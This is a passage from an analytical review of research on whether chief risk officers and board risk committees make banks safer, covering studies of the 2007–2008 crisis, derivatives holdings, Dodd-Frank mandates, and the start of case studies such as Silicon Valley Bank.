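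The two studies seem to disagree about directors with a background in finance. Ellul and Yerramilli count having one on the risk committee as a strength. In the sample of 372 banks, Aebi and colleagues found that returns during the crisis were about 4 points lower where such directors' share of the whole board was 10 percentage points higher. They cite work by Bernadette Minton and others that found banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk and did better before the crisis but worse during it. An expert charged with overseeing risk may behave differently from one charged with helping the bank grow.

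Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors did no better, and perhaps worse. They cite a study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries by David Erkens and others, which found worse returns at firms with more independent boards. One explanation is that boards acting for shareholders had pushed banks to take risks that looked profitable at the time.

This makes the result on reporting lines harder to interpret. If boards wanted more risk, reporting to them rather than to the chief executive would not have given a CRO a more receptive audience. The result makes sense if directors wanted growth but would have accepted less risk if someone had told them about the dangers. Aebi and colleagues could not test this because they did not observe what CROs told their boards.

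The paper nevertheless recommends that banks put the CRO on the same level as the chief executive, ideally with both reporting to the board, even though this may lower returns in normal times. The Basel Committee also wants the CRO to have a direct line to the board. There are good arguments for a direct line, but evidence from seven banks adds little support.

### Were the safer banks simply more cautious?

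Cautious banks may both avoid risk and build strong risk functions. They would then do well in a crisis even if the CRO had never changed a decision. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft calls this the risk-culture hypothesis, and it is the main alternative to the idea that strong risk functions make banks safer.

Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions, which fits this hypothesis, although their RMI scores were only about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Among the 248 banks in Aebi and colleagues' sample that had also been through the 1998 crisis, a bank whose shares had done 10 percentage points worse than another's in that crisis did about 4.5 points worse in 2007–2008. The two crises had very different causes, so a lasting appetite for risk is a natural explanation.

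Selection also works the other way, because some risky banks build strong risk functions to handle their risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores at banks with less capital, more derivatives trading, or chief executive pay that rose more with share volatility. The two kinds of selection partly offset each other, by an unknown amount.

Measuring a bank's culture directly would help, but it is difficult. *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (Sheedy) attributes the lack of evidence on risk culture in finance to this difficulty. Researchers have had to deal with culture indirectly.

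Ellul and Yerramilli first used fixed effects to remove any lasting caution from the estimate, and the link between RMI and tail risk remained. Aebi and colleagues similarly added each bank's performance in 1998 to their model. Their estimates for the reporting line became slightly larger, though the sample shrank to only 75 banks.

Neither method accounts for changes in a bank's appetite for risk, so Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrumental variable, which was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000.

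The estimates grew, whereas they should have dropped towards zero if risk culture explained the whole link. For the crisis years, the effect of one point of RMI on tail risk went from −0.029 to −0.049. For the longer period it went from −0.009 to −0.021, using data from 2001 onwards. Both new estimates are imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. The 95% range for the crisis years runs from −0.10 to just above zero, so this test alone can't rule out that the risk function had no effect.

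The instrument is also open to doubt, because banks of similar size may have had something else in common that affected their later risk. For example, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lifted some limits on the businesses banks could enter. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that the act was one reason banks strengthened their risk functions around then, but banks of a certain size may also have used it to move into riskier businesses. The model controls for size, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

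Ellul and Yerramilli sorted the banks into ten groups by size, and the instrument has nearly the same value for every bank in a group. They are in effect comparing about ten groups, but their margins of error treat each bank as a separate case and are probably too narrow.

Their last test used each bank's past risk to allow for the possibility that past losses shape both its risk function and its later risk. It gave an effect of −0.097 per point of RMI, about ten times their first estimate for 1995–2010. At that size, a one-standard-deviation rise in RMI would cut tail risk from 4.7% to 2.0%, which is hard to believe. The method passed a check on its assumptions with a *p*-value of 1.000, but a value that high is a common warning sign that a model has too many instruments for the number of firms, in which case the check can't detect a problem.

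Aebi and colleagues answer the rival explanation less well. They say that no valid instruments exist for their question, and rely instead on having measured governance in 2006, before the losses. The losses therefore did not cause the reporting line, but a cautious bank could have chosen both the reporting line and safer loans well before 2006. Kirschenmann raised this point in Helsinki, asking whether banks that take a lot of risk are more or less likely to have good risk governance, and how well the study's controls capture the risks banks were taking. The published version controls for capital, deposits, the share of assets in loans and the mix of income, but not for how risky the loans were.

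Ellul and Yerramilli accept that changing attitudes to risk probably explain part of their result, and claim only that these attitudes can't explain all of it. The best support for that claim is the fixed-effects estimate, which implies a modest benefit from a stronger risk function as a whole but does not show how much comes from the CRO.

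## Risk officers and the growth of bank derivatives

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, took a much less favourable view of CROs than Ellul and Yerramilli did. According to a summary from the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, they studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. They found that banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, but no more likely to use older and simpler kinds. The summary does not give the size of the difference.

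### What the banks held

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a share price. The oldest kinds are forwards and futures, which fix a price today for something the buyer will receive later. An option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a set price.

In a swap, two parties exchange payments. Suppose a bank agrees to pay 5% a year on $100 million and to receive whatever the market interest rate is that year. If the market rate is 6%, the bank gains $1 million that year. The parties never exchange the $100 million, which is called the notional amount and is used only to calculate the payments.

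A credit derivative passes on the risk that a borrower will default. A bank that sells one might collect $1 million a year for promising to cover a lender's losses on $100 million of a company's debt. If the company defaults and lenders recover 40% of their money, the bank owes $60 million. The bank earns a small, steady income and occasionally takes a huge loss, like Stulz's trader who sells insurance against a crash.

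Pernell and colleagues consider credit derivatives, swaps and over-the-counter (OTC) options the riskiest derivatives. In an OTC contract, two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. The other party may fail to pay, and the bank may be unable to get out of the contract at a fair price. The OCC, the federal office that supervises national banks, described the same two dangers in its derivatives report for the end of 2002. It added that customers like OTC contracts because banks can tailor them.

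The division between risky and traditional derivatives is imprecise. The OCC lists forwards as OTC contracts too, so they share these dangers. Swaps were already established, since American commercial banks held $2.1 trillion of them, by notional amount, at the end of 1991. Credit derivatives, however, were new. Banks first reported them in 1997, and their holdings grew from $55 billion at the end of that year to $635 billion five years later.

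The best-known example from the study contains a mistake. The University of Toronto and Newswise (2017), which carried the American Sociological Association's press release, report that JPMorgan's holdings of credit derivatives grew from $366 million in 2002, the year it promoted a CRO, to more than $1 billion a year later and more than $8 billion in 2008. The OCC's table shows $366 billion for 2002, so the first figure is a thousand times too small, and the other two probably are as well.

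### Risk experts who promised higher returns

Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between CROs and derivatives. One is that the risk experts whom banks promoted wanted more derivatives. In Pernell's account, banks turned to risk experts during the financial troubles of the 1980s, but the experts lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe. To show that they were still useful, they began to stress their ability to raise profits rather than prevent losses. After the scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on fraud and corporate oversight. Banks made their risk experts senior executives to show that they were taking risk seriously, which gave power to people who were now focused on raising profits.

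That goal was to maximize the risk-adjusted return, which a bank can calculate as

risk-adjusted return = expected profit / capital needed to cover possible losses

Suppose a lending team expects to earn $20 million and needs $200 million of capital, a return of 10%. A derivatives desk expects to earn $12 million and needs $60 million, a return of 20%. A CRO who wants the highest risk-adjusted return will move capital to the derivatives desk. But if the bank's models underestimate the desk's risk and it needs $150 million, its return is only 8%, and the CRO has moved capital to the less profitable business.

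A CRO with this goal may also see a safety margin as a waste. If the board accepts possible losses of $10 billion and the bank is running at $7 billion, a cautious CRO would welcome the gap, but one who wants higher returns would look for ways to take more risk. Pernell told Newswise that risk experts came to think such margins did nothing for shareholders and saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the limit. Stulz might call this good risk management if the limit is right and the bank measures its risk correctly, but the risk of new kinds of derivatives was hard to measure.

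This behaviour surprised sociologists, who had found that compliance experts tend to exaggerate what the law requires because doing so makes them more important. Dobbin (2016) argues in the working paper *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* that risk experts instead gained influence by presenting their methods of complying with the law as ways to earn higher risk-adjusted returns.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Figures on holdings show that banks with CROs had more of certain derivatives, but not whether the CRO proposed a trade, approved it reluctantly or never heard about it. In the study's abstract, Dobbin and his co-authors only suggest this explanation. Mikes's research gives it some support, since four of her 15 CROs were strategic controllers, who judged each business by its risk-adjusted results. But another four were strategic advisors, so the drive for risk-adjusted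 returns was not universal.

### Managers who leave risk to the expert

The other explanation is organizational licensing. It borrows from the psychological idea of moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. When a bank appoints a CRO, trading desk managers may decide that someone else is now handling risk, and so watch their own trades less carefully.

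Whether this makes the bank riskier depends on how much the managers relax. Suppose they used to stop 80 of every 100 dangerous trades, and 20 went ahead. The bank then appoints a CRO who stops half of the trades the managers miss. If the managers stay as careful as before, only 10 dangerous trades go ahead. If they relax and stop just 50, the CRO stops 25 of the rest and the other 25 go ahead, five more than before the appointment.

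Researchers cannot observe licensing directly in a bank's derivatives holdings. They would need records of what desk managers checked before and after the CRO's appointment, such as how many trades they turned down themselves. Without such records, researchers can only infer licensing from the higher holdings at banks with CROs.

The pattern across types of derivatives fits the experts' agenda better than it fits carelessness among managers. If managers had become careless in general, we would expect them to take bigger positions in futures and forwards too, but banks with CROs did not use more of those. This evidence isn't decisive, because managers may never have needed much restraint with such simple contracts.

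Comparing banks by how much authority their CROs have would be a clearer test of the two explanations. A CRO can push a bank into derivatives only if other executives listen, but managers might relax even if the CRO has no real power. If the link between CROs and derivatives were strongest at banks with influential CROs, that would favour the agenda explanation. An equally strong link at banks with weak CROs would favour licensing.

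### Chief executives and fund managers with a lot to lose

UCI School of Social Sciences' *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), an abstract of a talk by Frank Dobbin, names two groups that could stop CROs from investing too heavily in risky derivatives: chief executives who owned a lot of shares in the bank, and institutional investors, such as pension funds, with large positions in it.

A chief executive with $200 million in the bank's shares could lose nearly all of it if a gamble goes wrong, while one paid mostly in yearly cash bonuses keeps the bonuses she has already collected. A fund with a large stake also has a reason to watch the bank closely, because it cannot sell quickly without driving down the price.

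Other evidence on chief executives is mixed. In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli found lower tail risk at banks where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price. But they also cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did worse in the crisis. Shareholders may have wanted the risks that later went wrong, in which case a chief executive who shared their interests would not have restrained risk-taking.

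Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks had more volatile share prices when institutions owned more of their shares. This seems to contradict Dobbin's results, but Ellul and Yerramilli measured the total that institutions owned, while Dobbin was talking about large individual positions. Fifty funds with 1% each own half of a bank, as do two funds with 25% each. The fifty have little reason to study the bank's derivatives, and if they also own shares in many other companies, they may welcome the risk.

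It is also unclear whether these groups restrained the CRO or just preferred a cautious bank. A chief executive who dislikes derivatives would keep holdings low with or without a CRO. To show that these groups restrained the CRO, a study has to find that having a CRO raises holdings less at banks with such executives or investors than at other banks.

Pernell notes that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives than American banks. She wonders whether Canadian CROs had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and investors there restrained them. Either explanation would mean that CROs raise risk only under certain conditions. A third possibility is that American CROs had little to do with the growth in derivatives.

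### Did the expansion come before the officer?

A bank that plans to expand in derivatives has good reasons to appoint a CRO. It needs someone to build the models, reassure supervisors, and show customers that it can honour its contracts. It would then have both a CRO and large derivatives holdings even if the CRO did nothing to encourage trading. This would explain why Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks that traded more derivatives.

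JPMorgan, for example, promoted a CRO in 2002. By the end of that year, it already held more than half of all the credit derivatives at the 25 holding companies with the most derivatives, according to the OCC. It can hardly have built that position from nothing in the few months since the promotion. Because JPMorgan was a leading dealer in a fast-growing market, its holdings were likely to keep growing whoever was in charge of risk.

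The whole industry was expanding too. American commercial banks' swaps rose from $5.9 trillion at the end of 1995 to $25.6 trillion at the end of 2001, before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley. A bank that appointed a CRO in 2002 and only kept pace with its rivals would therefore have shown a large increase afterwards. JPMorgan's later growth is informative about the effect of a CRO only when compared with the growth of similar dealers that did not appoint one at the time.

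Pernell's account of the new laws partly answers the objection. If banks promoted risk experts to satisfy Washington, their reason was not a plan to trade more derivatives. But Sarbanes-Oxley applied to every listed bank, so it cannot explain why only some of them appointed a CRO, or why some did so years before others. Each bank still decided whether and when to appoint one, and its plans to trade derivatives may have influenced that decision.

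The most useful evidence would be each bank's derivative holdings in the years just before it appointed a CRO. The appointment would be a plausible cause of faster growth if the holdings began to outpace those of similar banks only afterward, but more likely a consequence if they were already doing so.

### Large holdings and large losses

Even if CROs did increase their banks' derivatives holdings, the banks did not necessarily lose more money. The OCC warns that notional amounts reflect how much business a bank does and are not a useful measure of its risk. At the end of 2002, American commercial banks held derivatives with a notional amount of $56.1 trillion. The OCC put their credit exposure, an estimate of what they could lose if the other parties failed to pay, at $594 billion, or about 1% of the notional amount.

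It's also impossible to tell from the size of a bank's holdings whether it bought or sold credit protection. At the end of 2002, the banks had sold protection on $291 billion of debt and bought it on $343 billion. A bank that buys protection on its own loans becomes safer, as long as the seller can pay. But in a study that measures credit derivatives by notional amount, that bank would count as a heavier user of a risky product.

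Banks' losses from counterparties failing to pay were small at the time. In the last quarter of 2002, banks wrote off $74 million on derivatives, or 0.012% of their credit exposure, compared with 1.81% of their business loans. But these write-offs exclude money that a bank loses because the market moved against it, and one quarter in 2002 is a poor guide to a crisis. JPMorgan's main bank had a credit exposure from derivatives of $284 billion, more than six times its capital.

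The claim that CROs helped to cause the 2008 crash therefore also requires evidence that these holdings led to losses. A researcher could check whether banks with CROs lost more on these derivatives in 2007 and 2008 than banks without CROs, after subtracting any gains on the loans or securities that the derivatives protected.

### Why another study found the opposite

In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with a higher RMI in 2006 traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. The two studies differ in several ways.

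| | Pernell and colleagues | Ellul and Yerramilli's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 157 largest | 74 large listed holding companies |
| Years of derivatives data | 1995–2010 | 2007–2008 |
| What they compare | Banks with and without a CRO | Banks with stronger and weaker risk functions |
| Derivatives | Separate types | All contracts held for trading, added together |
| Link with derivatives | More of the riskier types | Less trading |

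Simply having a CRO did not raise a bank's score on the draft's version of the RMI. When Ellul and Yerramilli tested the CRO's relative pay and the board committee separately, only the committee was significantly associated with less derivatives trading. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because an alert committee could restrain derivatives trading while the CRO encouraged it or made no difference.

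Differences in the CRO's authority are less helpful as an explanation. Pernell's argument is about risk experts who became senior executives, and those are the CROs who should raise a bank's RMI. The argument therefore doesn't support the idea that weak CROs were associated with more derivatives and powerful ones with fewer.

The purpose of the contracts may matter more. Ellul and Yerramilli counted only derivatives that banks held for trading, not those they used to hedge against losses elsewhere in the bank. The typical bank in their draft traded none and hedged with contracts worth 3% of its assets. Banks that hedged more also had lower expected volatility, judging by the prices of options that protect investors against a fall in the banks' shares. A CRO at an ordinary bank might therefore increase its use of swaps and make it safer, while trading desks at the largest banks followed a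 different pattern.

A few giant banks probably had a large influence on the draft's estimate, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured derivatives trading in billions of dollars instead of as a share of assets. Seven banks held almost 96% of all American commercial banks' derivatives at the end of 2002. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, but one unusual dealer could still shift the result. JPMorgan Chase had a much higher RMI than Citigroup in 2005 and 2006, yet in 2002 its derivatives had nearly three times the notional amount of Citigroup's. In the later version of the paper, the link between the RMI and derivatives trading was no longer significant, so the draft is weak evidence against Pernell and colleagues.

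## What happened when US law required risk officers

The banks in the studies described so far chose whether to appoint a CRO. After the 2007–2008 crisis, American regulators required the largest banks to have one. Most already did, but researchers could study what happened to the few that had to appoint one.

### The rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, to make listed ones with at least $10 billion in assets set up a board risk committee. Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* describes two rival proposals in Congress. Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell wanted risk committees at public companies in every industry, to protect shareholders. Congress mostly followed Senator Christopher Dodd, who wanted them only at large financial institutions, to protect the financial system.

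The Fed added the requirement to have a CRO, which the act does not explicitly mention, in rules it proposed in December 2011 and finalized in March 2014. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a bank holding company with $50 billion or more of assets had to appoint one. Banks of that size had until January 1, 2015 to comply, and smaller banks that needed only a committee had until July 1.

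A bank needed a separate risk committee and could not just add risk to the audit committee's duties. The risk committee had to have an independent chair, meet at least once a quarter and include someone with experience of managing risk. The CRO had to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, which combines the two reporting lines that Aebi and colleagues compared. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also requires the CRO's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. For banks with at least $100 billion, it makes risk the committee's only job and requires the committee to review a report from the CRO at least quarterly.

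In May 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the Fed revised its rules to match in 2019. The continuously updated online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still showed the $50 billion figure in July 2026. The threshold for a CRO has stayed at $50 billion.

Many banks had risk committees or CROs before Congress required them. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* gives the example of Fifth Third Bancorp in Cincinnati, which had a risk and compliance committee from August 2003 and also had a CRO before the law required one.

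### Four banks that had to appoint a CRO

Balasubramanyan and colleagues collected 980 yearly observations on their 94 listed banks. They first ran an ordinary regression and found that daily share volatility was about 0.2 percentage points higher at banks with a CRO than at otherwise similar banks without one. Riskier banks may have been more likely to appoint a CRO, which could explain the gap, so the researchers used the legal requirement for a better test.

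The table shows average daily volatility at the four large banks that had to create the post and the 19 that already had it. The last row, calculated from the averages, gives each fall as a percentage of the starting level.

| | Four banks that had to appoint a CRO | 19 banks that already had one |
|---|---|---|
| Before (2005–2010) | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| After | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Change in percentage points | −1.2 | −1.5 |
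| Change relative to the starting level | −48% | −47% |

Volatility fell by about half in both groups. The difference-in-differences is

(1.3 − 2.5) − (1.7 − 3.2) = −1.2 + 1.5 = +0.3 percentage points

On this measure, the four banks became slightly riskier than if they had followed the other 19. The difference is not statistically significant, and it reverses in percentage terms, as the last row shows, with the four banks' volatility falling by slightly more than the others'. A comparison in points can make banks that start at a higher level look more successful because they have further to fall.

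Balasubramanyan and colleagues then controlled for size, profits, capital, lending and other characteristics. The estimated increase in volatility was then 0.4 percentage points, significant at the 1% level, or about 23% of the median bank's volatility of 1.7%. Using the same method, they estimated that tail risk rose by 1 percentage point, compared with a median of 3.6%. But they found no significant change in the banks' expected default frequency or derivatives trading.

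There are two strong reasons not to conclude from these figures that requiring a bank to have a CRO made its shares much more volatile.

One is the number of banks. The group has only four, so if a lawsuit or a bad takeover raised one bank's volatility by 1.6 points, that alone would raise the group's average by 0.4 points. The usual formulas for statistical significance also tend to overstate it when so few firms are on one side of a comparison. A safer check would be to pick four of the 23 banks at random, thousands of times, and count how often they differed from the rest by as much as the real four did.

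### The effect of the crisis years

The other reason is the financial crisis, which raised volatility more at the 19 banks that already had a CRO and so made their later fall look larger. From 2005 to 2010, these banks' daily volatility averaged 0.7 points higher than the other four's. If the two groups were equally volatile in the four calmer years, the whole gap came from 2008 and 2009, when the 19 banks' volatility would have been about 2 points higher.

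When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the estimate for the CRO fell from +0.4 points to −0.1 and was no longer significant. The evidence that mandated CROs increased volatility therefore depends on data from two turbulent years before the law.

The study covers too few banks to distinguish a CRO who achieves nothing from one who makes a bank considerably safer. The published figures for the calmer years imply a 95% range from roughly 0.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher, though rounding makes this imprecise. At a bank with typical volatility, that ranges from a cut of more than a quarter to a rise of about a sixth.

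The study also could not test how a mandated CRO performs in a crisis, because the years after the mandate were mostly calm. A CRO who prevents rare disasters would have had little chance to demonstrate that ability.

The timing of the rules is another complication. Balasubramanyan and colleagues treated the law's passage in July 2010 as the moment when the four banks had to act, but the Fed did not propose the CRO requirement until December 2011. A bank that appointed a CRO in between may have expected the rule, or may have wanted one anyway, in which case selection is again a problem. The Basel Committee was already recommending a CRO in 2010.

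The four banks may also have changed less than their new job titles suggest, since a chief credit officer may already have been doing much of a CRO's work. The researchers could not tell from public biographies whether a CRO had the experience the rules required, or reported in practice to both the committee and the chief executive.

### What the published version changed

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), a journal article, reports no evidence that either a CRO or a risk committee affects a bank's risk. Earlier drafts were less neutral about CROs. LeBow College of Business's summary of the August 2022 draft (*Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, 2023) still described weak evidence that the CRO raised risk.

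*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes the final version of the study, which extended the data to 2018 and added bad loans as a fifth measure of risk. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, covering both committees and CROs. The mandate was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the remaining 83%.

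Those percentages amount to about four results in favour of the mandate and 17 against it, out of 120 tests. If the mandate had no effect and the researchers used the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about three in each direction. Seventeen would be hard to attribute to chance if the tests were independent, but they use many of the same banks and the same crisis, so one peculiarity of the data can affect many results.

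"No evidence of an effect" is therefore a better summary than "CROs raise risk". But extending the data to 2018 does not increase the number of large banks that lacked a CRO when the law passed, and there were still too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to compare those on either side of it.

The four banks may also be a poor basis for judging CROs in general. By 2010 most large banks had decided they wanted a CRO, and these four had not. If they were right about their own needs, the law forced CROs on the banks with the least to gain from them. LeBow College of Business offers this as one explanation for the result. If it is correct, CROs could have helped the other 19 banks even if they did nothing for these four.

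### Risk committees that the law required

There is more evidence on board risk committees, because the $10 billion threshold affected more banks. This evidence is indirectly relevant to CROs, because the CRO reports to the committee and depends on it for support against other executives. If requiring a bank to have a committee changes nothing, a new CRO may struggle to change anything either.

In the 2019 working paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared 14 banks that had to set up a committee with 38 that already had one. After controlling for other differences, they found no significant effect on volatility or tail risk. They also found no sudden drop in volatility at the asset threshold where the requirement began. Volatility averaged 1.9% both among banks with $6.5–10 billion of assets and among those with $10–13.5 billion.

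One measure did favour the committees. At banks that had to bring their committees up to the law's standard, the chance of default within a year fell by an estimated 0.22 percentage points relative to other banks, or about half the median bank's 0.41% chance. The working paper concludes that this effect disappears when 2008 and 2009 are excluded, but its own table excluding those years shows a fall of 0.235 points, significant at the 1% level, at banks that previously had no committee.

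This result is still fragile. The simple averages show the opposite, since the chance of default fell by 0.17 points at banks that already had a committee and by only about 0.04 points at banks that had to create one. The effect also disappeared when the researchers compared banks near the threshold. The evidence is too weak to conclude that mandated committees prevented defaults, but the evidence that they did nothing is more mixed than the abstract suggests.

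Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the mandate in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, published in the Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis. They used data on listed American banks from 2003 to 2018, and counted a large bank's committee as voluntary if the bank set it up before 2010 and as mandated if it was set up in 2010 or later. The mandated committees had no significant effect on volatility, tail risk, loan losses, bad loans, profits or share returns.

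The dividing line is a reasonable guess at banks' motives, but it will misclassify some banks, because risk committees were spreading even where nobody required them. In 2003, 5% of the banks in the sample had one. By 2018, 71% did. Even among banks below $10 billion, which the law did not cover, the share was 54%. Some large banks that set up a committee after 2010 would probably have done so anyway.

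### Risk committees that boards chose

Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee suits only some banks. A bank that mostly lends to households and small firms can follow its risks through ordinary accounting figures, such as loan losses, which its audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives needs forward-looking estimates like value at risk. No standard rulebook governs these estimates, and checking them takes time and expertise. A separate committee can do that work, but directors who aren't on it may pay less attention to risk.

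Evidence from before the law mostly fits this account. In 2006, banks with a committee were larger and more complex, and had less capital to absorb losses. In the fullest version of the statistical model, banks whose directors had more financial expertise were less likely to have a committee, perhaps because the whole board could handle risk.

Banks that voluntarily set up a committee before 2010 had lower tail risk afterwards, but also higher volatility, lower share returns and a lower return on equity. Volatility and tail risk usually rise and fall together. For them to move in opposite directions, these banks' shares must have moved more on ordinary days while falling less on the worst ones. A committee that prevented disasters while allowing everyday risks might produce this pattern.

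The crisis may also have influenced these results. Banks that chose a committee between 2003 and 2009 were often large and complex, and the crisis probably affected them differently from simpler banks. The statistical model controls for events that affected all banks equally in a given year, but not for a crisis that hit some kinds of bank harder. Boards that set up a committee may also have made other changes in the same year.

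According to the abstract, voluntary committees were associated with lower risk, "especially when these committees possess greater risk expertise". The detailed results only partly support the claim about expertise. Greater expertise on voluntary committees was associated with fewer bad loans, but not significantly associated with tail risk. Bad loans were lower by 0.25% of assets when half the committee were experts than when none were. In 2006, bad loans averaged 0.5% of assets at banks with a committee.

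Expertise on these committees also went with a higher Sharpe ratio, which measures how well a share rewards investors for its risk:

Sharpe ratio = (share return − return on a safe asset) / volatility of the share return

Suppose a bank's shares return 10% a year with 25% volatility, and a safe asset returns 2%. The ratio is (10 − 2) / 25 = 0.32. If the committee gets the bank to drop a business that adds risk but no profit, volatility might fall to 20%, which would raise the ratio to 0.40. If the committee instead lets the bank expand into a riskier business with higher returns, the return might rise to 14% and volatility to 30%, which also gives 0.40.

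The Sharpe ratio is therefore a better test than volatility of whether a risk committee is doing what its board wants. The ratio rises when a bank avoids what Stulz calls bad risks, and does not fall when the bank takes good ones. But a lucky run of returns also raises the ratio, and it does not measure losses that fall on people other than shareholders.

The measure of expertise is also broad. Directors counted as experts if they had served on another firm's risk committee, worked elsewhere as a finance chief or treasurer, or earned an MBA. The measure excluded members who also sat on the audit committee. Many people with an MBA have never managed a bank's risks, so the result may partly reflect some banks' tendency to recruit well-qualified directors in general.

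The risk committees that some large banks set up voluntarily before the law did not obviously protect them in the crisis. Of 61 banks with at least $10 billion of assets in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. Stulz and colleagues found no significant difference between banks with and without one in volatility, tail risk, bad loans or share returns in 2007 and 2008. The committees' expertise made no significant difference either. Ellul and Yerramilli had found lower tail risk at banks with experienced and active committees, but they also considered how often a committee met, and they counted committees that combined risk with audit. Stulz and colleagues had only 77 observations for this test, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

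Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a less favourable 2015 study by Chris Hines and Gary Peters of financial institutions that chose to form a risk committee between 1994 and 2008. Hines and Peters concluded that the effect was largely symbolic, which suggests that a board may volunteer for a committee without being serious about it. However, they looked at short-term outcomes, so they would have missed benefits that took years to appear. Both their result and the later one could be right if many boards set up committees for show while a smaller number filled them with experts and used them.

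How a board oversees risk may matter more than whether it has a committee for it. *Risk governance*, a study in Cranfield University's repository, examined American bank holding companies that adopted new practices after regulators intervened. It reports a strong association between boards' work on risk appetite and both performance and tail risk. But banks could differ in how willingly and how well they adopted these practices, so better management could explain some of the association.

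### What the committee chairs described

To find out whether the committees did any real work, Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours. All 18 chairs who answered a question about their main contact at the firm named the CRO. The chairs usually spoke with the CRO by phone as well as in person, and none described a chief executive interfering. One chair said that the CRO passes on bad news earlier as the relationship improves.

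This evidence helps show how a CRO can influence a board. A CRO who can phone the committee's chair can raise a concern without waiting for the next quarterly meeting or the chief executive's permission. The committee also has a source of information other than the chief executive.

The chairs reported little conflict. On a scale where 1 meant "never", they rated how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy at 1.7 on average. Executives may have dropped proposals they knew the committee would dislike, much as Berg's risk managers rejected few loans but deterred weak ones. The committee may also have been too ready to agree. The interviews can't settle this, because the chairs were describing their own work and had reason to present it as worthwhile.

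The chairs said that regulatory matters took up 54% of their meeting time on average. They spent much of that time preparing for inspections or dealing with the results of the last one. A committee that meets for three hours each quarter would have about five and a half hours a year left for everything else. A rule meant to make directors think about risk could therefore leave them less time to consider risks the regulator has not raised.

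It's unclear how serious this problem was. Stulz and colleagues had two AI language models classify the transcripts of the 14 bank interviews. Among the interviews with a clear answer, one model classified 38% of the committees as having enough time to discuss new issues, and the other classified 75% that way. The researchers themselves thought the burden varied a lot and was heaviest at banks subject to regulators' stress tests.

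### Why a mandate might leave risk unchanged

An active committee and a capable CRO could follow every rule without changing the bank's risk. Stulz and colleagues point out that a board that had decided against a committee has no reason to change how much risk it wants to take when the law imposes one. The board may even take more risk if better information shows that it has been too cautious. Balasubramanyan and colleagues add that risk may have risen at some banks and fallen at others, leaving the average unchanged.

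Wishnick's explanation is that the Fed never gave the committees a different goal. Congress wanted to protect the public, but directors still work mainly for shareholders, who gain from risks while deposit insurance, other banks or taxpayers bear the worst losses. He argues that the Fed could have told committees to put the bank's safety first, tied their members' pay to it, and taken action against directors who knowingly ignored breaches of risk limits. It did none of these. US banks added a committee and an officer but kept the same goals, so their experience can't show what would happen if regulators changed the goals too.

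## Large bank losses where the risk officer was absent or ineffective

After a very large loss, investigators can read emails and committee minutes that researchers rarely see, and trace what happened after an analyst raised a warning. Sometimes the warning never reaches the executive who could have acted on it (missing information). In other cases, the people who hear it lack the power to act (missing authority) or have that power and don't use it (missing will). The losses at Silicon Valley Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Credit Suisse involved these failures to different degrees.

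### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year would sell for about $76 if new bonds paid 4.5%. A bank can avoid that loss by holding the bond for the full ten years, but it may have to sell early if depositors withdraw their money.

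The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that at the end of 2022, the bonds SVB meant to hold to maturity had unrealized losses of $15.2 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity of $15.5 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day the California regulator closed the bank.

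SVB had no CRO for most of 2022, although the law required a bank of its size to have one. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), the bank began discussing the CRO's departure early in the year, and the CRO stepped down on April 29. The inspector general reports that managers had doubts about the CRO's experience and qualifications. SVB (2023) announced a successor on January 4, nine weeks before it failed.

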